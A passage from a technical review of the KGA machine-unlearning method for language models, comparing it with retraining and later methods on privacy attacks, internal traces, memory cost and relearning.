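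KGA's main practical advantage is speed. On LEDGAR, deleting 100 provisions took KGA, Bad Teacher and LCODEC far less time than retraining or SISA. The paper does not state whether KGA's time includes training the two helper models, and it describes the extra resources they need as trivial without giving a figure. The helper trained on the extra set could be reused for many requests, but every new forget set needs a new $A_f$. Training $A_f$ should be quick with 100 examples and a pretrained starting point, but a company comparing KGA with retraining would still want to know the total time, including training the helpers.

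### Hard sentences, deleted words and bigger requests

A random forget set mixes easy and hard examples, so Wang and colleagues also tested them separately. They had the original translation model translate its own training sentences, sorted these by BLEU into five groups, and took 100 sentences from each as a forget set. Retraining lowered BLEU on the forgotten sentences, but KGA raised it for the two groups with the lowest original scores, as one would expect from a method that pulls every example towards the same median gap. The averages in the main comparison don't show this difference, which is the most direct evidence in the paper that KGA does not reproduce retraining.

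In this experiment, the model retrained without the easiest sentences also translated the test set slightly better than the original model, and Wang and colleagues suggest that deleting certain data could improve a model. Retraining without the hardest sentences gave a smaller improvement, which they attribute to chance, but chance might explain both results.

In another experiment, they deleted every training pair whose English side contained the word "sister". They report that neither the retrained model nor KGA's could produce the word afterwards. The original model translated "Schwester" alone as "sister", the retrained model as "Nurse" and KGA's as "Girl". The retrained model's answer makes sense because "Schwester" can also mean a nurse in German, and pairs with that meaning stayed in the data. KGA's model also used this meaning in a sentence about Layma and her sisters, which both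 models translated with "nurses". But in a sentence on inbreeding among white tigers, the retrained model wrote "nurse and brother" and KGA's wrote "daughter to brother".

Deleting "energy" led both the KGA model and the retrained model to translate "Energiepflanzen" (energy crops) as "power plants". Some of KGA's other translations got worse in ways that the retrained model's did not. With "become" deleted, KGA translated a sentence about coordination growing more difficult with the introduction of cyber weapons as "even harder to get into cyber weapons". These are a dozen chosen examples, with no count of how often the two models agree. They do show that KGA can remove a word and leave a plausible substitute. There is no reason to expect this from Bad Teacher, which uses a random target.

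Wang and colleagues tested how much KGA can delete at once, using forget sets of 10 to 2,000 PersonaChat conversations. KGA kept its test performance up to about 200 conversations, or some 2,000 examples, which is 2.5% of the dataset. Retraining was stable throughout, and SISA did badly even with small deletions. A limit of 200 conversations is enough for occasional requests from individuals, but it would not be enough for a publisher withdrawing a large share of the training text unless the developer could unlearn it in several rounds, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

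KGA also worked on two other translation models, a 40-million-parameter LSTM (an older recurrent design) and BART-Base, a pretrained transformer with 251 million parameters.

| Translation model | Forget-set LPD | Forget-set PDLP | Test BLEU after KGA (before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.95 | 98% | 25.3 (26.4) |
| Transformer | 0.91 | 94% | 28.4 (29.0) |
| BART-Base | 0.87 | 96% | 33.1 (34.3) |

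The method evidently doesn't depend on one architecture. Its mismatch with retraining on individual sentences doesn't either, since the LPD is close to 0.9 in all three cases. BLEU on the test set falls by about 2% of its original value for the transformer but 4% for the LSTM, so the loss varies more than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call it similar.

### Can an attacker tell?

A membership inference attack tests forgetting more directly. Wang and colleagues trained a shallow translation model on 30% of the original training set and recorded its outputs on those sentences and on the rest. They used these outputs to train an attacker to distinguish sentences a model was trained on from sentences it wasn't. They ran the attacker on the outputs of the translation models under test.

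The attacker's F1 was 87.7 against the original model, 84.1 against Bad Teacher, 75.6 against KGA, 71.0 against SISA and 70.9 against the retrained model. KGA thus closed about 72% of the gap between the original and retrained models, and Bad Teacher about 21%. This is a good result for KGA, though the remaining 4.7 points suggest that some information about the forgotten data is left. The F1 scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the proportion of seen sentences in the test, which the paper does not give. If half are seen, an attacker who labels every sentence as seen gets 66.7.

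A more serious objection is that the attack on KGA applies one decision rule to all examples. Hayes and colleagues call this a "population" attack and distinguish it from attacks that fit a separate rule to each example. Suppose a model gives the correct translation of an easy sentence a probability of 0.95 if it trained on the sentence and 0.90 if it did not, and that for a hard sentence the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20. A single cut-off of 0.70 would classify the easy sentence as seen and the hard one as unseen, whether or not the model trained on them. Separate cut-offs of 0.925 and 0.40 would classify both correctly.

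Their stronger attack, U-LiRA, works out such a rule for each example. The attacker trains many models on data that include the example and then unlearns it, and trains many others without the example. For every model the attacker records $o = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer, and fits a normal distribution to each group. If these have means $\mu_1$ (unlearned) and $\mu_0$ (never seen) and variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$, the estimated probability that the target model once trained on the example is

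$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}.$$

After perfect unlearning the two distributions coincide and the answer is always one half.

Hayes and colleagues compared a population attack with U-LiRA on 10,240 unlearned image classifiers, each made to forget 200 pictures from one class. With no unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. Against the two best unlearning methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to guessing, while U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large. They did not test KGA, but it uses a single target for easy and hard examples, which is the sort of weakness U-LiRA exploits. Wang and colleagues trained the KGA paper's small models on a single graphics card, so running U-LiRA on them would be laborious but feasible.

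Hayes and colleagues found that the weak and the strong attack ranked the unlearning methods in much the same order, so KGA's lead over Bad Teacher may well hold under a better attack. It is much less certain that KGA comes close to retraining.

Unlearning can also expose people who never asked for deletion. Hayes and colleagues found that a method combining gradient ascent with further training on retained data made nearly 70% of the retained examples easier to identify as training data. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect for SFTC, which fine-tunes on retained data while confusing the model about the forget set. KGA also trains on retained examples, but it matches the original model's outputs rather than the true answers. Nobody has measured whether this makes those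 examples easier to identify.

### Traces inside the model

Every score so far depends on a model's outputs. KGA's training objective also uses only outputs, so it doesn't require the model's inner layers to resemble those of a retrained model. *Deep Contrastive Unlearning for Language Models* (He, Sarwar and colleagues, 2025) criticises KGA by name for this. The paper's alternative, DeepCUT, changes the internal representation of a forgotten example, pushing it away from examples with the same label and towards examples with other labels.

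He and colleagues did not settle the point in their experiments. They compared DeepCUT with retraining, fine-tuning, gradient reversal and SISA on finding names in text, but did not run KGA. They also judged success by outputs, counting a lower score on the forget set as better. On one social media dataset, the retrained model had an F1 of 54.55 on the forgotten examples and DeepCUT had 32.25. If the standard is to match retraining, DeepCUT overshot by 22 points, much more than KGA did in any of its results.

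Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, did look inside. For each record $x$ they took the activations in the last hidden layer of the unlearned model and of a retrained one, and computed the cosine similarity $s(x)$ between them. Their main score is

$$M_2 = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} s(x) \;-\; \underset{x \in D_r}{\text{median}}\; s(x).$$

$M_2$ is zero if the two models agree as closely on forgotten records as on a typical retained record, and negative if a trace of the forgotten records remains. On ten tabular datasets, four unlearning methods passed the usual output tests, including a membership attack. Yet $M_2$ was negative for all four methods at each of three forget-set sizes, significantly so in 10 of the 12 cases. A fifth method, Bad Teacher, also passed the output tests and left such traces. KGA was not among the five methods.

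The traces in these small models are tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.005 on a scale where 1 means identical direction. They also depend on whether the median or the mean is used. When Cosma and Finke switched from the median to the mean in a simpler test, the number of significant results fell from 12 of 12 to 3, and five results changed sign. Cosma and Finke don't show how an attacker who sees only a classifier's outputs could exploit the traces.

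Their experiment with faces is harder to dismiss. They trained a network to classify photographs by gender and then deleted all the pictures of certain people. A second score ranks how close each forgotten record lies to its nearest retained neighbour inside the model, and its expected value is 0.5. When the deleted people made up 1% of the data, the score was 0.94 before unlearning. Across the forget-set sizes, gradient ascent and fine-tuning left it between 0.70 and 0.91, and no method brought it to 0.5. In a language model trained on clinical notes, however, the score started between 0.50 and 0.54, so there was little memorisation to find. This setting is the closest of theirs to KGA's, and it gives no strong reason to expect large traces in KGA's models. Such traces matter most if a company releases the model's parameters or lets customers use its internal representations.

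### No independent test found

A brief search found no independent study that ran KGA as a baseline. *MU-Bench* (Cheng and Amiri, 2024) would be a natural place to test it, because it compares unlearning methods on the same data and models. Its tasks include classifying film reviews and summarising conversations. Its main experiments cover five methods, including Bad Teacher but not KGA, and KGA is also missing from its table of existing methods.

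Cheng and Amiri also reject similarity to a retrained model, the standard Wang and colleagues use to judge KGA. They argue that an unlearned model can differ from a retrained one and still have forgotten, and that a retrained model often remains undesirably accurate on the deleted data. They therefore count low performance on the forget set as success. By that measure, Bad Teacher's BLEU of 0 is the best result in the translation experiment and KGA's 29.4 is poor. Low performance seems the wrong goal for a request to delete personal data, because a model can translate an unseen sentence well without revealing anything about its training data. It makes more sense as a goal for toxic or dangerous content, where the developer wants to remove the ability itself.

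Cheng and Amiri's benchmark would be demanding for KGA by any standard, because it deletes between 1% and 10% of the training data. On PersonaChat, KGA maintained its test performance only when no more than about 2.5% of the training data was deleted.

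## Can KGA be used on large language models?

KGA's loss function can be applied to large language models because it needs only output distributions, and these models produce one for every token they write. Wang and colleagues also place no restriction on the architecture. But a model with 7 billion parameters is 28 times as large as the largest one they tested, and at that size KGA's helper models and data requirements become serious obstacles.

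### Memory

KGA uses four models of the same size ($A_D$, $A^*$, $A_f$ and $A_n$). If each has 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, its weights take up 14 GB, so the four need 56 GB. KGA also updates every parameter of $A^*$, which adds 14 GB for the gradients. Wang and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages for each parameter. At 32 bits each, these add another 56 GB. The total is 126 GB, not counting the intermediate results of the computation. The RTX 3090 graphics card used in the KGA experiments has 24 GB, and four copies of the largest model tested would take about 2 GB.

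A developer could avoid much of this. The reference gap involves only fixed models, so the developer could compute it once for each new text, store it as a single number and unload $A_n$. The helper $A_f$ is also fixed, so the developer could save its outputs on the forget set to disk. These outputs have to be whole distributions, because $A^*$ keeps changing and must be compared with them again at each update. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the distributions for 100 texts of 200 tokens each would take up about 1.3 GB.

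Adapters would save more. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

Training changes only $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, there are 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. If $A^*$, $A_f$ and $A_n$ were all adapters on the original model, all four models could share one copy of its weights, since switching the adapters off gives back $A_D$.

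| Arrangement | Memory for weights |
|---|---|
| Four full models | 56 GB |
| Reference gaps on disk, $A_n$ unloaded | 42 GB |
| $A_f$'s outputs on disk as well | 28 GB |
| One frozen model with three adapters | slightly over 14 GB |

Wang and colleagues let the helpers start from a pretrained model, so using adapters for the helpers would be a small change to their method. Making $A^*$ an adapter would be a bigger change, which they did not test. Qiu and colleagues report that standard LoRA often does poorly at selective unlearning because it can't change the model enough. They also warn that anyone who can switch off an added module may recover the forgotten content. The developer could prevent this by merging the adapter into the model's weights and deleting the original weights.

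### Data

The extra set may be harder to obtain than the memory. It has to resemble the training data, but the original model must not have been trained on it. If the model was trained on much of the public web, this rules out most text that is easy to collect. Text written after training ended is not ruled out, but it mentions new people and events, so the model may predict it badly, which would distort the reference gap. Outsiders often can't check what a model was trained on, because the developers of many leading models do not publish their training data.

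KGA also needs the retain set. Its algorithm takes the full training data as input and draws batches from the retain set at every step, even though Wang and colleagues call SISA impractical because the developer has to keep the whole dataset. A small sample might be enough, but they don't report how small. For a general-purpose model, the sample would have to cover a very wide range of abilities, since the retain loss only measures changes on the sampled texts. Wang, Zi and colleagues (2025) note in *Balancing Forget Quality and Model Utility* that determining a retain set for a large language model is often difficult.

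Both problems are smaller if the data to be forgotten came from fine-tuning. For example, a company that fine-tuned a model on its customers' letters knows which letters it used, and can use next month's letters as the extra set. This is a much more plausible use of KGA than removing a web page from the original training data.

### What the surveys say

Three surveys of unlearning give reasons to doubt that KGA suits large models. *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists KGA's independence of model structure as a strength, but considers the method hard to apply because it fine-tunes all the parameters. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) adds that KGA needs two further models and outside data. Lizzo and Heck describe the family of methods in which a model learns from teacher models as resource-intensive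 at scale. These judgements are based on the method's design, not on measurements of the resources KGA uses on a large model.

The objection that KGA requires full fine-tuning is weaker than it looks. Gradient ascent, as Jang and colleagues used it, also updates all the parameters. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues place both methods in a category they consider impractical for large models in most cases, but researchers have since run gradient ascent on models with 7 billion parameters. The objections specific to KGA are that it needs helper models and an extra data set.

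Two of the surveys also misdescribe the method in ways that matter to anyone implementing it. The unlearned model starts as a copy of the original model, but Si and colleagues write that it starts from $A_n$, the model trained on the extra set. A copy of $A_n$ would have nothing to forget, and training with the retain loss would have to reproduce almost everything the original model learned. For a large model, that could take nearly as much compute as retraining.

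Blanco-Justicia and colleagues write that KGA minimises the difference between the unlearned model's predictions on the forget set and the original model's predictions on unseen data. Wang and colleagues rejected this direct match in favour of matching gaps. Direct matching would need neither $A_f$ nor $A_n$, the two models that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues criticise KGA for requiring. Their criticism therefore applies to the actual method but not to the one they describe.

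### SeUL, a later method from KGA's first author

KGA's first author, Lingzhi Wang, came to share the surveys' view. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Forgetting*, a paper published at the AAAI 2025 conference, call training extra models "expensive and impractical for large language models". They add that KGA's scores depend on a retrained model, which can be prohibitively costly to produce at that size. Their new method, SeUL, has no helpers and no extra set in its loss. It applies gradient ascent only to the sensitive parts of a text, by minimising

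$$\sum_{s \in s^x} \sum_{t \in s} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $s^x$ is the set of sensitive spans in text $x$. In a letter that gives someone's address, the model would unlearn the address and leave the polite phrases around it alone.

SeUL can choose the spans automatically. It selects tokens that the original model gave a low probability, assuming that private details are rarer than common knowledge. The threshold can be the average log-probability of the text's tokens. (The printed formula gives the sum, which would select nothing because no single log-probability can be lower than the sum.) For evaluation, ChatGPT marks the sensitive spans and then scores each one without its context, and the researchers discard those that score zero.

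To check the automatic rule, two people marked 50 texts by hand. The rule covered 72.0% of the spans they marked, and ChatGPT covered 75.1%. But the rule selected 13.7% of the text, while the annotators marked 3.1%. The rule also has a weakness for unlearning. If the model has memorised a phone number perfectly, it gives the number a high probability, so the rule may skip it.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues introduce two scores. Sensitive memorisation accuracy (S-MA) is the percentage of sensitive tokens that the model ranks first when given the true text up to that point:

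$$\text{S-MA}(x) = \frac{\#\{t : x_t \in s^x \text{ and } \arg\max p(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) = x_t\}}{\#\{t : x_t \in s^x\}}.$$

Sensitive extraction likelihood (S-EL) measures what the model writes by itself. The tester cuts the text at every possible point, lets the model continue, and compares the continuation with the real one:

$$\text{S-EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n} \text{S-OVL}_n\big(f(x_{<t}),\, x_{\ge t}\big).$$

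Here $T$ is the length of the text and $f(x_{<t})$ is the model's continuation. S-OVL is meant to be the share of $n$-token sequences in the continuation that also occur in the real text, counting only sequences with sensitive content. The printed definition checks only whether the sensitive part of a sequence occurs in the real text, which it always does by construction. Anyone reusing the score should check the code.

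The experiments covered five models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and made each model forget 32 passages of 200 tokens each. The table compares SeUL with gradient ascent on the whole passages. All values except perplexity are percentages, and S-EL uses sequences of ten tokens.

| Llama 2 7B | S-EL | S-MA | Accuracy on all tokens | Classification accuracy | Dialogue F1 | Dialogue perplexity |
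|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9 | 58.2 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 52.1 | 9.7 | 21.0 |
| SeUL | 1.2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 53.6 | 10.4 | 16.3 |

SeUL made the model forget more than gradient ascent did and damaged it less, though classification accuracy still fell by 3.3 points. The figures don't show that SeUL's forgetting was more selective. S-MA was 80% of the accuracy on all tokens in the original model, 77% after gradient ascent and 88% after SeUL. SeUL therefore reduced the recall of ordinary words proportionally more than that of sensitive ones, possibly because its selection rule is broad.

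Wang, Zeng and colleagues did not run KGA, so their argument against it is based on the resources it needs. SeUL also has a different goal from KGA, since it only aims to make certain words unlikely. Even SeUL relies on unseen text to some extent, because it uses Jang and colleagues' stopping thresholds, which are averages over such text. But those averages are much easier to obtain than the full extra dataset KGA needs to train a helper model.

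### Other methods with helper models

Several later methods also train additional models, which suggests that "impractical" was too strong. This similarity to KGA is not evidence that they developed from it.

E2URec, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Unlearning of Large Language Models for Recommendation*, removes users' histories from language models that recommend films or books. It uses two teachers. The original model is the teacher for retained data. For forgotten data, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the original further on the forget set and observes which tokens become more likely. The second teacher's logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) are

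$$v_f = v - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v_{\text{aug}} - v),$$

where $v$ are the original logits and $v_{\text{aug}}$ those of the fine-tuned copy. The student learns to match this teacher on the forget set, and only its LoRA parameters change, about 0.7% of the total.

In the three-word example, the original model gives "help" a probability of 0.90. If further fine-tuning raises the logit of "help" by 0.9 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the teacher gives the three words probabilities of about 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 with $\alpha = 2$, the value used in E2URec. With $\alpha = 8$, the probability of "help" drops below 0.01. The teacher provides a separate target for each forgotten example, which KGA's random pairing does not, but the formula does not ensure that this target matches the output of a retrained model.

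In a test on film ratings, 20% of users asked for deletion. With a model of 220 million parameters, E2URec took 941 seconds, compared with 5,279 for retraining, and its outputs were slightly closer to the retrained model's than SISA's were. The paper's title refers to large language models, but the largest model in the paper had 770 million parameters, so the results provide little evidence about models with billions. The paper does not cite KGA.

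Wang, Zi and colleagues tried the same kind of subtraction on Llama 2 7B, though they mention KGA only in a list of earlier fine-tuning methods. Their method, RKLU, trains the student to match the teacher by minimising the KL divergence from student to teacher, which penalises the student for keeping probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. TOFU's main score is the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the unlearned model and a retrained one, and a value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting. RKLU scored 0.97, 0.79 and 0.52 after deleting 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. With the divergence in the opposite order, it passed only at 1%. They used two 80 GB graphics cards, so fine-tuning a helper with 7 billion parameters is feasible for a well-equipped laboratory.

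Other methods leave the original model's parameters unchanged and correct its outputs during generation. Lizzo and Heck describe Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), by Ji and colleagues, which trains an assistant model to remember the forget set and perform poorly on the retained data. Subtracting the assistant's logits from the original model's suppresses content from the forget set. Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) train two smaller models, one with the forget set and one without, and use the difference between their logits to steer the large model. Two such models with a billion parameters each would add 4 GB to a 14 GB model, compared with 28 GB for two full-sized ones.

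However, this approach must keep the helpers in memory and run them for every token, whereas KGA no longer needs its helpers once unlearning is finished. The original weights also still contain whatever the model had learned, so the approach doesn't help a company that wants to release them. Smaller helpers would save memory in KGA too, but the gaps would then reflect differences in model size as well as in training data.

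### Which methods researchers now compare

Qiu and colleagues reviewed more than 180 papers and 18 benchmarks. They list 31 papers that use TOFU, 17 that use WMDP (multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge) and 10 that use MUSE (mainly the removal of copyrighted text). The KGA paper is in none of these lists, which is unsurprising because it is older than the benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues cite KGA elsewhere for its retain loss and its use of BLEU.

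The choice of baselines in later experiments is better evidence. Wang, Zi and colleagues knew of KGA, but compared RKLU with gradient ascent, two methods that teach the model to answer "I don't know", subtraction of parameters, and negative preference optimisation (NPO). NPO modifies gradient ascent so that it slows down as it succeeds. Its loss on a forgotten answer is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

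where $p$ is the current probability of the answer, $p_0$ its probability under the original model and $\beta$ a positive constant. Once $p$ is far below $p_0$, the loss is nearly flat and the model stops changing much. NPO needs only one stored number per forgotten answer from the original model and no helpers, which makes it far simpler to run than KGA.

A more recent comparison, *μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covered a similar set of methods and did not include KGA. It tested gradient ascent, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data, NPO, and LingTea, a method designed for several languages. The tests used Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and checked whether facts deleted in four languages also disappeared in four others. LingTea came first in 58 of 84 comparisons in the languages used for unlearning.

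Their benchmark would nevertheless suit KGA well. It contains 250 invented people, and Hwang and colleagues fine-tune the model on 200 of them. The other 50 could serve as the extra set, and the benchmark includes a reference model trained without the deleted people. WMDP would be a poor fit, because models do well on it by losing an ability.

### Relearning

Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it to try to recover what it has forgotten. Lizzo and Heck list resistance to such relearning among the open problems for large models. Wang and colleagues report no relearning test of KGA in their main experiments. Their membership inference attack doesn't test relearning because it doesn't change the weights.

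There is no particular reason to expect KGA to resist relearning, since its loss controls only the model's outputs at the end of unlearning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that even removing the information itself does not guarantee slow recovery. A fair test would fine-tune the unlearned model and a retrained one on part of the forget set, and compare how quickly each recovers the rest. If the unlearned model recovered it much faster, some trace of the deleted texts would probably remain.

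KGA also trains a helper model, $A_f$, on exactly the texts that someone wanted removed. A company would have to delete $A_f$, any adapter or stored outputs made from it, and the original model before it could say that it no longer held a model trained on the data.
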